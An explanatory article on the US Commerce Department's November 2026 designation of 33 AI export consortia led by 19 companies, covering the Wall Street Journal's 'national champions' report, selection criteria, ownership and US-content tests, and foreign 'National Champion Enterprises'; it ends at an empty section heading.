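# The Trump administration's AI "national champions" of November 2026: the companies named, the selection rules and the absences

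## The Wall Street Journal's report and the official announcement

The US Department of Commerce runs the American SI Exports Program to help American companies sell artificial intelligence to foreign governments and businesses. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name since autumn 2026 for AI of every kind. On November 16, 2026, Commerce published the program's first selections, 33 combined offers of hardware, software and services led by 19 companies. One day earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration was about to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions". The Journal was very probably describing the same selections, although Commerce's announcement did not use the phrase "national champions" and its numbers do not quite match the Journal's.

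A national champion is usually a company that a government backs as its country's main competitor in an industry. Most governments back only one or a few per industry. The Journal's list was different because it included direct rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both develop AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft both rent out computing power. The administration was planning to back a large part of the American AI industry in foreign markets, rather than choose one company over another.

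### What the Journal reported

The Journal's story, by Yoko Kubota and Amrith Ramkumar, appeared on Sunday, November 15, and cited people familiar with the plans. Stan (2026) summarized it the next morning in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, on the technology news site The Next Web. The story named the chip designer Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but left some twenty other companies unnamed. According to the story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would unveil the full list, possibly within the next week, though the timing could still change. In Taiwan, 吳 (2026) pointed out in *川普政府擬將輝達等逾20家AI公司列為美國「國家冠軍」* that neither the complete list nor the criteria for it were public.

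According to the Journal, the administration wanted to persuade foreign governments and companies to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI by bundling American chips, models and other products into packages that are easier to buy than the separate parts. 吳 said the packages should help American companies compete with Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and network equipment. Stan noted that in October Chinese state media had reported that Beijing had cleared two model developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, to take their models overseas.

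The Chinese financial news site 金融界 relayed further details in *特朗普政府拟推出AI“国家冠军”计划！英伟达、微软、亚马逊等20多家巨头入选* (2026). Companies named national champions would get faster decisions on export licenses for chips and other technology, government help with business abroad, and access to federal financing, according to a website that Commerce had set up for the program. The government had first announced the program about a year earlier, without naming any companies.

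The story appeared three days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Lutnick was under pressure at the time. His department both promotes American exports and restricts some of them, and 金融界 reported criticism that it had failed to close loopholes in its rules.

Many outlets repeated the Journal's story within a day, but Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. The Reuters wire story ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*. The "dozen" in the headline is a mistake, since the text has "more than two dozen". On the morning of November 16, the list of "national champions" was still based only on what unnamed people had told one newspaper.

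### The program behind the report

The program was much better documented than the list. President Trump told Commerce to organize exports of complete AI systems in Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A "stack" is everything an AI service runs on, from the chips to the application that a user sees. *Department Of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the trade lawyer Abrams (2025), reports that the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, launched the program on October 21, 2025.

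At that point the program existed largely in name. A week after the launch, Commerce published a request for information in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, and gave the public until November 28 to comment. It wanted advice on such basic questions as what belongs in the technology stack, who should be allowed to join a group of exporters, which foreign markets to target, what the government should contribute and how officials should judge proposals.

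On March 16, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited proposals from groups of companies for 90 days from April 1, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). By then the rollout had suffered delays and some confusion, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase*. Some of the confusion may have continued after the announcement, which described both "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that can supply a complete system at any time, and "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single foreign deal. The formal notice in April, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, covered only pre-set consortia. On-demand consortia had to wait until November 30 to apply.

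The U.S. Department of Commerce stopped accepting applications for standing teams on June 30. A week later, in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), it reported 78 applications and promised to review each in full.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The new term can mislead newcomers because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Here it also covers ordinary chatbots and data-labeling software. The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program, with the same legal basis and applicants.

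Commerce's own pages show traces of the switch. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a page about a planned gateway for exports of this technology, dates from March 2026. Staff last changed it on October 2, three days after the order, but the banner image still has the old name, "National AI Center". On November 19, Stan (2026) applied the new name even to the 2025 order, describing it in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* as an order on exporting the American "SI" technology stack. Anyone searching for documents on the program needs both names.

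### Packages, consortia and the menu

What Commerce published on November 16 was a list of packages, and the distinction between a package and a company is easy to lose.

A full-stack package, as Commerce defines it in the American AI Exports Program's *FAQs*, combines everything a foreign buyer needs for a working AI system. It has five parts, or layers:

- hardware built for AI
- data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the information that a model works with
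- the AI models themselves
- security measures
- applications for the end user

Salesforce, which makes business software, offers one of the 33 packages. It runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture, Hyperforce. Informatica software handles data governance, and customers' AI agents run on Salesforce's xGen models or on models from other developers, as Stan reported. A foreign ministry that bought the package would get a system for its office work without having to choose a chip supplier, a model and a security vendor separately.

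A consortium is the company or group of companies behind a package. According to *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a note by the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, a consortium can have any number of members, but one must be the "anchor member", or lead company, which files the proposal and is responsible for the other members. The other companies in the package are partners. A company can be in several consortia at once, and can lead one package while supplying a layer to another.

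The commerce secretary decides whether to designate a package, which means accepting it into the program, after consulting other parts of the government. Commerce then puts the package on what it calls a menu, a public list from which American trade officials make offers to foreign governments and companies. The list is meant to help sales, and nobody abroad has to buy from it. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, noted that selection can lead to government support but is not an export contract.

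IANS also gave a count that many headlines left out. Commerce had chosen 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several companies lead more than one consortium.

### Whether the two lists are the same

The best evidence that the Journal had described Commerce's list in advance is the program's website. According to 金融界, a site that Commerce had built for the program listed three benefits of being a "national champion". The American AI Exports Program's website lists the same three for designated consortia: government advocacy abroad, priority in export licensing, and priority access to federal financing. Commerce also launched the exports program in October 2025 without naming companies, which matches the Journal's description of a program that was about a year old and had not yet named any. A second Commerce program with all of these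 features seems unlikely.

Some outlets had linked the Journal's report to the exports program before Commerce published anything. Stan's article of November 16 mentioned the program and its 78 applications alongside the report, and EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) treated the "national champions" as companies to be named under the program. The journalists had inferred this link without confirmation, but the inference was sound, and the timing soon supported it. The Journal's sources expected an announcement within a week, and one came the next day, with a statement from Lutnick.

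This evidence shows that the Journal was writing about the exports program, but it doesn't fully establish that the report was about the 33 packages. Commerce could designate packages on one day and give some of the companies behind them a grander title on another. Most of the evidence against the report being about the packages bears on that possibility.

Commerce did not use the phrase "national champion" on the day of the announcement. Nor did at least one of the winners, Armada, which sells computing infrastructure and leads one of the chosen consortia. In its press release of November 16, Armada (2026) called itself a "priority team leader". One would expect both to use "national champion" if it were the official title, but its absence proves little. The Journal's phrase may have been informal talk among officials that never reached the final text. Commerce also had a reason to avoid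 it, because the program's rules already use a very similar term, "National Champion Enterprise", for certain foreign companies.

The numbers are harder to reconcile, because the Journal reported more than two dozen companies and Commerce named 19 lead companies. If the Journal's sources were counting leaders, either they were wrong or the list shrank at the last moment. If they were counting packages, "more than two dozen" is an odd way to describe 33. Most likely, they were counting companies in any role, since it would not take many partners on top of the 19 leaders to pass two dozen. That reading also suits a newspaper story, because a reporter would care more about which companies were included than about which ones filed the paperwork. This is still a guess, as the Journal's sources did not explain how they had counted.

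On November 19, three days after the official announcement, Stan wrote in The Next Web that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "reportedly set to be named" national champions. Her wording is weak evidence that the administration had a separate list still to come, because the sentence links only to her own November 16 article, which summarizes the Journal's report. It shows only that she had not treated the Journal's report and the announcement as the same story.

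The week that the Journal's sources had mentioned ended on November 22, and no separate list of "national champions" appears to have followed by early December, which makes a single list more likely. The sources warned that the date could slip, so a later ceremony is possible. A statement from Commerce or a follow-up in the Journal that equated the two lists would settle the question.

Until then, it is sensible to assume that the official list is the only one and that "national champion" is the Journal's name for a company on it. The phrase gives a company no legal standing. A company's position in the program depends on whether it leads a designated package, supplies part of one, or does both.

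## The companies on the official list

Commerce listed the 33 packages as a "consortia menu" on the program's website, siexports.gov. The table below includes 14 of the 19 lead companies.

Six of the fourteen are certain. IANS named Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake from the published list, and Armada and Salesforce each announced their own selection. The other eight are reported leaders, and their rows are less certain.

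| Lead company | Main business | Packages led, with reported partners | Basis for the lead role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | At least one | Reported |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | At least one, with Nvidia, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce and SAP | Reported |
| Armada | Portable data centers | At least one, with Dell and Microsoft | Armada |
| Cisco | Network equipment | At least one | Reported |
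| Dell | Servers and other computers | At least one | Reported |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Servers and network equipment | At least one | Reported |
| IBM | Business software, consulting, large computers | At least one | IANS |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | At least one | IANS |
| Nvidia | Chips for AI | At least one | Reported |
| OpenAI | AI models | At least one | Reported |
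| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | At least one | IANS |
| Salesforce | Software for sales and customer service | One, with models from outside developers | Stan |
| ServiceNow | Software that automates office work | At least one | Reported |
| Snowflake | Data storage and analysis | At least one | IANS |

Only Salesforce's package count is firm. If each of the 19 companies leads one package, 14 are left over. IANS wrote that "several" companies lead more than one, so those companies share the other 14, and some of them probably lead three or more.

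Six of the fourteen companies mainly sell equipment: AMD, Nvidia, Armada, Cisco, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. OpenAI is the only one whose main business is AI models. The five missing names could change that balance, but a company can clearly lead a package without developing any model, as long as its partners can supply whatever it lacks.

### Why the counts differ

Reports of the announcement give several numbers that count different things. There are 33 packages and 19 package leaders, but a count of every company named in any role is harder to find.

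It is easy to mistake the number of packages for the number of companies. The Next Web's headline correctly placed Salesforce "among 33 groups", but a hurried reader could take it to mean that 32 other companies won a place. The IANS count of 19 leaders also appeared in the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), but that article is the same report, so it doesn't independently confirm the number.

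Neither 33 nor 19 limits how many companies can take part, since a consortium can be any size. But adding up the members of every package would give far too high a total, because many of the same companies appear in more than one package. Amazon's package reportedly has five partners, and four of them (Nvidia, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks and Salesforce) lead packages of their own. Only SAP, a German maker of business software, adds a new company to the count, while Armada's two reported partners, Dell and Microsoft, add none.

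The Journal's "more than two dozen" means at least 25 companies. Anthropic, which reportedly supplies two packages and leads none, and the 19 leaders make 20 American companies. Five more American partners across the 33 packages would bring the total to 25, which makes it more plausible that the Journal's sources were counting companies in every role.

The total can also vary by one or two depending on how subsidiaries and foreign companies are counted. The Journal named Amazon, but the reported leader is its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Salesforce owns Informatica, whose software is in the Salesforce package, so Informatica would add to a count of brands but not to a count of companies. A count limited to American companies would exclude SAP.

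### Amazon and Microsoft

Leaders can fill the five required layers in very different ways.

What the reported partners of Amazon Web Services sell suggests who does what in its package, although the division of work is unconfirmed:

- **Hardware:** Amazon's data centers, with chips from Nvidia
- **Data:** probably Amazon's own storage and data services, since none of the five partners specializes in preparing data for AI
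- **Models:** OpenAI
- **Security:** Palo Alto Networks
- **Applications:** Salesforce and SAP

Amazon didn't strictly need all these partners, since it designs its own AI chips, Trainium, and trains its own models, Nova. It may still sell both through the package, but it has apparently put better-known products beside them. That makes commercial sense because a foreign ministry that already runs its accounts on SAP, for instance, would find the package easier to adopt than one that replaced everything.

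Microsoft is certainly a leader, but the contents of its packages are less clear. It could fill most of the layers alone. Its cloud service, Azure, supplies computing power, and its Fabric software organizes a customer's data. It trains some models itself and sells access to others, including OpenAI's. Its Defender products handle security, and its Copilot assistants are applications for office workers. Its main gap is in chips, since it designs some of its own but also relies heavily on Nvidia's. The designated packages may follow this pattern, but that is a guess.

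### Armada

Armada is much smaller than either company. It builds movable data centers and brings them to the customer, which could be a mine, a military base or a government that doesn't want its data to leave the country. Conventional cloud customers instead send their data over a network to a large, distant data center.

In its November 16 press release, Armada called itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". "Sovereign" here means the customer keeps control of its data and the systems that process it. This is a selling point in a program aimed at foreign governments, some of which worry about depending on American companies as well as Chinese ones.

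The package reportedly combines Armada's modular data centers with systems from Dell and Microsoft. An earlier product shows how such a combination works. On March 31, Armada (2026) announced that it had combined its Galleon data centers and management software, the Armada Edge Platform, with Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that runs on machines at the customer's own site. According to Microsoft's *Building sovereign AI at the edge*, the two companies designed the combination for places with poor or no connections, equipment that has to move or start work quickly, and customers with strict rules about where data may be kept.

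If the export package resembles that product, Armada and Dell would supply the hardware and Microsoft much of the software that runs on it. The models and applications would have to come largely from Microsoft or other suppliers, because Armada's business is infrastructure. The product was already on sale in March, so at least part of the package is probably a working system.

The March announcement came one day before Commerce opened applications, so Armada may have had the program in mind. But companies often announce partnerships, and the product was for any customer with these needs.

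### Salesforce

Salesforce has built its package mostly from its own products. Hyperforce, which runs on infrastructure in the United States, fills the hardware layer, and Informatica fills the data layer. The models layer combines xGen with outside models. For applications, Stan named Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

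Hyperforce is hardware only in a loose sense. It is a way of organizing software across data centers, and Salesforce has long run it on clouds rented from companies such as Amazon, so the chips and servers very likely belong to someone else. A buyer of Salesforce's package would get access to a service rather than a physical data center like the one in Armada's package.

Stan's description does not list security as a separate product. Every package must include it, so Salesforce presumably relies on protections within its platform or on a supplier that drew less attention.

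Salesforce deliberately leaves the choice of model open. Its news release, which Targeted News Service carried on November 20, advertised "governed data, model choice, and agents". The company offers to connect a customer's records to whichever model the customer prefers and doesn't claim to have the best one itself, so the package could stay useful as models change.

Governments are among the intended buyers. Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, Missionforce, leads the bid. The company told Stan's readers that its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries and in all 15 US Cabinet departments. These figures are Salesforce's own and cover existing business, not sales through the program.

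### The other leaders

The best clue to the packages led by Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow and Snowflake is each company's usual business. Cisco, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise can supply much of the equipment in a data center but need partners for leading models. Snowflake is strongest in data, Palo Alto Networks in security and ServiceNow in applications, so each probably depends on other companies for most of the remaining layers. IBM is the exception because it sells computers, data software, security products and AI agents, and trains its own models, called Granite.

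The 33 packages are therefore probably less varied than they appear. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both build servers around Nvidia's chips, and Amazon rents out machines that contain them. A foreign buyer who compared three packages could easily find the same chips in all of them. The packages would then differ mainly in who runs the system, where the data is stored and which company provides support.

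## How companies were selected

Neither Stan's account of the Journal's story nor the Reuters version in The Jerusalem Post mentions any selection criteria, and 吳 said that none were public. But the Journal was very probably describing the exports program, whose criteria had been public for more than seven months.

The selection criteria are in the call for proposals that the International Trade Administration opened on April 1, 2026. In July, after applications had closed, the agency said it would review every application under those criteria. Commerce had reserved the right to change the call by a later notice, but there is no sign that it changed the criteria, so the April text is the best guide to how the November list was chosen.

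Officials only approve or refuse the packages that companies submit. They do not survey the industry and pick companies themselves, although the phrase "national champions" suggests they do. A company that neither applied nor joined another company's application could not get onto the list, however good its products were.

### Who could apply

Every application needed a lead company. That company and its ultimate parent both had to exist under US law and have their main place of business in the United States, so a foreign group could not lead through an American subsidiary. SAP, the German company reportedly in Amazon's package, could join a consortium but not lead one.

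The lead company also had to "affirm" that it had experience doing business abroad and could manage delivery in several countries. Commerce set no minimum number of years, countries or sales, so this test probably kept out few serious applicants. A company with a majority owner from a country of concern could not be the lead company either. Commerce took its definition of "country of concern" from the defense authorization law for 2026, and China is the most relevant such country here.

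The rules for the rest of the consortium were loose. A consortium needed no particular legal form, and one company could in principle qualify alone if it covered everything. Rivals could team up, but they got no exemption from antitrust law. On the American AI Exports Program's FAQ page, Commerce said it expected agreements between the members to exist and encouraged lead companies to include evidence of them, but it did not require written proof. A partner's name in a package is therefore slightly weaker evidence of that company's commitment than a lead company's own signature.

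The one firm rule about membership was that the company supplying the most by value in each layer had to belong to the consortium. Applicants measured value by the factory price of goods and the contract price of services. The rule prevented an applicant from, for example, building its package around a famous model whose owner had not joined.

Smaller suppliers could take part as subcontractors without joining a consortium. Applicants still had to tell Commerce about the largest subcontractors, up to two each for hardware, data and applications. A package can therefore include products from companies outside its consortium, which is another reason the menu may not list every company that stands to gain.

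### The five layers

A standing consortium had to cover all five layers. The table combines the April call with the plainer descriptions on the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page.

| Layer | What it covers | Main test for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cooling, cloud services | Presumed acceptable with 51 percent US content |
| Data | Tools that collect, clean, label and manage data | Not from a country of concern |
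| Models | Large general models or more specialized ones | Owner at least 51 percent American, with another route for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for the models, the data and the machines | Not from a country of concern |
| Applications | Finished products for a particular use, such as health care or farming | Not from a country of concern |

Commerce promised to interpret these categories "expansively" so that applicants could offer products that customers can use. The hardware layer, for example, includes cloud services, so a company that rents out computing power can fill it without shipping servers. This is why Salesforce could count Hyperforce as hardware.

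A consortium must be able to offer all five layers, but a customer does not have to buy them all. A foreign hospital group that already owns a data center, for example, could buy only the models and applications. Commerce insisted on all five layers mostly because of the executive order, which left it little room to drop this or the order's other requirements. According to the request for information in the Federal Register (2025), the order required full-stack packages and required applicants to name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help they wanted.

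The five-layer rule favored companies that were very large or well connected. Microsoft can fill most layers with its own products. A small company with one excellent security tool had to find partners for the other four layers within the 90-day application window, unless it had started early. Such a company can take part more easily through an on-demand consortium, which needs to cover only the layers a particular deal requires. But that route opened on November 30, two weeks after the first list came out.

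### The 51 percent test for hardware

Commerce presumed that a package's hardware was American enough if US content made up at least 51 percent of its total value. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, American assembly and services connected with the manufacturing. Even a server from a Texas company can have low US content if most of its parts and assembly come from abroad.

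An example with invented figures shows how the test works. Suppose a consortium offers hardware worth $100 million from three suppliers:

| Supplier (invented) | Value of hardware | US content |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $55 million | $25 million |
| Maker of network equipment | $25 million | $12 million |
| Maker of storage systems | $20 million | $9 million |
| Total | $100 million | $46 million |

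The server maker supplies the most, so it has to be a member of the consortium. The other two can be subcontractors. US content comes to 46 percent, which is $5 million short. Adding $80 million of American software to the package would not change the result, because the test covers only the hardware layer.

The consortium could close the gap by moving $5 million of work from foreign factories to American ones. It could instead add wholly American equipment, but that would take about twice as much money because every added dollar raises the total as well as the American part. If the consortium adds *x* million dollars of equipment, (46 + *x*) / (100 + *x*) must be at least 0.51, so *x* must be at least about 10.2.

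The consortium could also leave the hardware unchanged and apply at 46 percent. In the April call, the International Trade Administration wrote that missing the 51 percent mark does not automatically disqualify a package, and that making reasonable efforts to reach it does not automatically entitle an applicant to designation. Officials could also ask the applicant to adjust the hardware. At 46 percent, the consortium would lose the presumption in its favor and have to persuade the government that the package serves the national interest.

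The call is not entirely consistent on this point. In another passage, Commerce treats the hardware test as a requirement that it waives only case by case, and it refers applicants seeking an exception to a section about foreign suppliers. That section doesn't obviously cover a consortium of American companies that manufacture in Asia. The sentence about disqualification is probably the better guide because it addresses the shortfall directly, but an official who wanted to reject the 46 percent package could find some support in the text.

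The definition of US content is also hard to apply to cloud services, which belong to the hardware layer. It is based on manufacturing, which is easier to trace for a server than for a subscription, and the call gives no method for calculating what share of a year's cloud subscription comes from American manufacturing.

### Who owns the models

For AI models, Commerce looked at ownership instead of manufacturing. Americans had to own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owned a model in the package. Countries of concern, their companies and their citizens could not own or control the model's owner through a voting or ownership stake.

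That last condition is slightly stricter than its counterparts elsewhere in the call. For other suppliers, Commerce objected to a majority stake held by a country of concern. The condition for model owners omits the word "majority", so a Chinese investor with a minority stake large enough to give it control could be a problem. Model developers often have many investors, including foreign funds with investors of their own, so working out who owns 51 percent may take some effort. The American AI Exports Program lists being unable to affirm the ownership requirements as an example of why an application might fail.

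Open-weight models had a second way to qualify. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the model. Commerce accepted a foreign-owned open-weight model if an American company that met the ownership tests made it usable in the package, including installation, fine-tuning, security and support. For example, a consortium could include a French laboratory's open-weight model with an American company running it.

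The Commerce Department ruled out every package that contained an open-weight model by a developer from a country of concern, such as China. The rule excludes DeepSeek's models even if an American company runs them on American machines. This is presumably because the program exists to sell an alternative to Chinese AI, and including DeepSeek would undercut that purpose.

American companies can take a Chinese open-weight model, train it further on their own data and sell the result under a new name. The call does not make clear whether the Chinese company or the American one counts as the developer of such a model. The rule's purpose suggests that Commerce would refuse the model, but the ownership test alone might not exclude it.

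Commerce can also make rare exceptions and accept a foreign company as the main supplier of hardware or models in a package for that company's home country.

### Chinese companies and Chinese parts

The rules for data, security and applications were looser. These suppliers did not need American owners, but they could not come from a country of concern or have a majority owner from one. SAP can therefore supply applications to Amazon's reported package without special permission.

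The ban on companies from countries of concern covered consortium members, subcontractors and local partners, which are the companies in the buyer's own country that install a system or train its users. For example, a Malaysian installation company with a Chinese majority owner could not take part. This could constrain consortia in countries where Chinese companies have invested heavily in telecommunications, presumably including some that the administration would most like to win over.

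The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the call in its full title as "Excluding PRC Companies and Technologies" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China), which is accurate for companies and models but slightly too strong for hardware. Commerce required applicants to disclose hardware products and services from countries of concern, which would make little sense if no package could contain them. The most likely reading is that a Chinese company cannot be a member or subcontractor, but a server with some Chinese parts deep in its supply chain can still qualify if the applicant reports them. Any server maker would have found a total ban on Chinese parts hard to meet.

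### The decision

Passing these tests only made an application eligible. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then had to decide whether the package was in the national interest and consult the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, was in a court dispute with Anthropic at the time. The call gives none of these agencies a veto, so Lutnick could in principle have approved a package over their objections.

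The International Trade Administration listed four considerations for the decision:

- whether the application complied with the program's requirements
- whether the package could advance the goals of the executive order, which are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries
- whether the package posed security risks, for instance because of who might use it and for what
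- whether its cybersecurity was in line with American standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or with comparable standards in the target market

Compliance mostly repeats the eligibility tests, and cybersecurity is fairly technical. Policy goals and security risks require harder judgments. On policy goals, Commerce indicated that an application would generally be stronger if it named a market with proven demand, where American officials could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A package for a government about to sign with Huawei would fit this description well. But applicants didn't need a buyer, and Lutnick could approve a package for any foreign market.

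The list of considerations does not include price, technical quality or the applicant's finances. Officials could consider them under the policy goals, since a bad or overpriced product is unlikely to extend American leadership, but they were not required to. Designation is therefore weak evidence that a package is better than its competitors.

Commerce also ruled out a fixed scoring formula. No single consideration had to be decisive, and officials could weigh the four differently for different packages and markets. They did not rank the applications against one another or cap the number that could succeed. Commerce would designate any package that Lutnick found to be in the national interest.

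The process was therefore closer to licensing than to a competition. The 19 lead companies convinced the government that their packages were acceptable and useful, and did not have to outperform other applicants. OpenAI's selection did not take a place from any other model developer, so the government could also approve its direct rivals.

### The timetable

Commerce intended to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that. A later passage in the call gives "14 days" without the word "business", which would shorten the process by about a week. Commerce also promised to consider applications on a rolling basis, so that early applicants would not have to wait for the deadline.

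Events did not follow the timetable. The table shows when decisions were due under the version with the later deadlines, if Commerce found an application complete on the last day allowed.

| Application filed | Completeness check due | Decision due | Further wait until November 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, the first day | April 21 | June 20 | 149 days |
| June 30, the last day | July 21 | September 19 | 58 days |

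The list came out 139 days after applications closed, about two months after even a company that applied on the last afternoon should have had its answer. As far as the public could see, the rolling process ended in a single batch. Stan described the 33 packages of November 16 as the program's first.

The delay doesn't prove that Commerce missed its own deadlines. Commerce had said only what it "intends" to do, and the 60 days began when officials considered an application complete. They could ask for more information first, which would postpone the start. Commerce also promised to notify successful applicants in writing, so some companies may have known weeks before the public announcement. But incomplete paperwork and private letters seem unlikely to explain the whole delay. Officials had to review 78 applications, each with up to five layers of suppliers, and consult four other parts of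 the government, which was probably more work than the timetable allowed for.

### Why 33 of 78 is not an acceptance rate

Commerce received 78 applications and designated 33 packages. It has not said that it refused the other 45 applications, so 42 percent (33 of 78) may not be the true success rate.

Commerce called the 33 packages an initial group. Some of the other 45 applications may still have been under review in November, and others may have been incomplete or withdrawn, so the acceptance rate among decided applications could be much higher than 42 percent. If Commerce had refused 20 and was still considering 25, which are again invented figures, the rate so far would be 33 out of 53, or 62 percent. If it had refused none, the rate would be 100 percent. The 42 percent figure is the lowest possible rate for the first round, assuming that each application was for one package.

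The total of 78 may include two versions of the same package. Unsuccessful applicants may submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of what they have changed. Under a rolling review, a company that applied in April and was rejected quickly could have applied again before June 30. This probably did not happen often, because decisions came slowly.

Refused applicants can also return, although it is not clear when. In April the Department of Commerce (2026) announced an "Inaugural Call for Proposals", and it marked the June 30 deadline as the end of "Round 1" for standing consortia. Both phrases imply more rounds. A company absent on November 16 could appear on the menu in 2027 without any change in the rules.

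Nobody outside the government can calculate the share of companies that succeeded, because Commerce has not published the number of companies behind the 78 applications. That share may differ from the success rate for applications, which was 33 of 78, since a large company that took part in five applications and succeeded with one is on the list.

### Discretion and reasons

The rules barred officials from accepting a foreign lead company, a Chinese subcontractor or a package without a security layer. Most other matters were left to their judgment, including how broadly to define a layer, whether to forgive a shortfall in US content, how much weight to give each consideration and what the national interest was. The promise to designate every package that is in the national interest binds the secretary only after he has made that finding himself. Under the call's legal terms, the government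 has no obligation to designate anything.

There is a reasonable case for this much freedom. A portable data center for a mine and a cloud service for a foreign ministry have little in common, and a points system that fitted both would probably measure the wrong things. Security judgments can also depend on secret information. Because there was no cap, a generous decision for one applicant did not harm the others as it would in a contest for a single contract.

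This process could allow favoritism, because officials who can change the weight of each consideration from case to case can reach and defend almost any result. The risk would matter less if they published their reasons, since outsiders could then check whether similar packages received similar treatment. Commerce does not appear to have published its reasons for any individual decision, whether on the 33 successful packages or on any applications it may have refused.

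The American AI Exports Program's FAQ page gives a general answer to the question "Why was my proposal not selected for the program?" It explains that designation may not be in the national interest because of concerns under any of the four considerations. In its national security example, an application can fail because people associated with any member of the consortium are under criminal investigation or indictment over compliance with export controls. One partner's legal trouble could therefore cause the whole package to be rejected. Because criminal investigations are often secret, the public might never learn the reason.

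Commerce has some reason to keep details of individual applications confidential. They contain prices, supplier names and technical details that companies would not want competitors to see, and the call promised to protect properly marked business secrets as far as the law allows. But a sentence or two on why each successful package served the national interest would reveal almost none of this. The call promised unsuccessful applicants a notice of non-selection but not an explanation, and those who apply again must explain what has changed.

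## Foreign companies and the official term "National Champion Enterprise"

The Wall Street Journal used "national champion" for American companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. But under the program's rules, a National Champion Enterprise (NCE) is always a foreign company, so Nvidia could not become one. An NCE supplies either the largest share of a package's hardware by value or the package's AI models, and it can do so only in a package for its own country.

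Both terms describe a company that a country treats as its own, but the country differs. The Journal uses "national champions" for American companies that Washington wants to help sell abroad, while an NCE is a company from the buyer's country, such as a Saudi company in a package for Saudi Arabia. American companies need no special permission to take part, but a foreign company can become an NCE only by exception.

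The April call for proposals uses "national champion" only for foreign companies, so a reader who comes to it from the news could wrongly conclude that OpenAI needed an exemption or that the Journal's list included foreign companies.

### Where the Journal's phrase came from

No public evidence settles whether the Journal took its phrase from the rules, officials or ordinary business language. Stan and the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post both put the phrase in quotation marks, but neither explained who chose the words.

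金融界 comes closest to an answer. It gives "National Champions" as the program's name and implies that Commerce's website uses it too, which would make the phrase Commerce's own. But the American AI Exports Program's FAQ page does not mention national champions. 金融界 may have combined the Journal's wording with the website's list of benefits, so its account is weak evidence that the term is official in origin.

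### How a foreign company becomes an NCE

A foreign company cannot apply for the status by itself. The American lead company has to name it in the consortium's application and ask for it to be treated as an NCE. Every application must explain how the package serves US policy, but when it names a foreign company, the lead company must also explain why including that company advances the American national interest.

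The commerce secretary then decides, after consulting the departments and White House office that review every package. In its April call, the International Trade Administration reserved the exception for "exceptional cases" and promised to consider each one separately, but it did not say what makes a case exceptional.

The foreign company's own government has no formal part in choosing it. Under these rules, Saudi Arabia's "national champion" is a company that an American company proposes and the US commerce secretary accepts. That may limit the exception's appeal to governments that worry about dependence on the United States. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026) says many of them want American technology without looking dependent on Washington, and criticizes the call for giving them little say in what the program offers. It gives the example of France,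 which put its government Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud and switched to a French supplier after years of controversy. A French company at the center of an American package might have softened the objections, but it would not have removed the worry about American access to the data if Microsoft still ran the machines.

With approval, the package's hardware no longer needs 51 percent US content, and the owner of its AI models no longer needs to be at least 51 percent American. The lead company must still be American, and the ban on members from countries of concern still applies. Simpson Thacher lists those countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

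Foreign companies seem to receive the status when their package is approved, not through a separate award. According to the call, those that fill the main hardware or model role in packages approved this way "will be known as" NCEs. An outsider who knew exactly what each company supplied could therefore work out which ones had the status. If Commerce followed its own rules, any package on the menu whose largest hardware supplier is foreign must have received the exception.

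The home-country limit is badly drafted. Read literally, "their home country" means the home country of the "consortia with foreign firms", but a consortium with an American leader has no foreign home country. The limit must apply to the foreign company, which is also how Simpson Thacher reads it. A single package therefore cannot have NCEs from two countries. In a package for Saudi Arabia, a Saudi company could be the main hardware supplier under the exception, but a Canadian model developer would have to qualify in some other way.

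### HUMAIN, NTT and SAP

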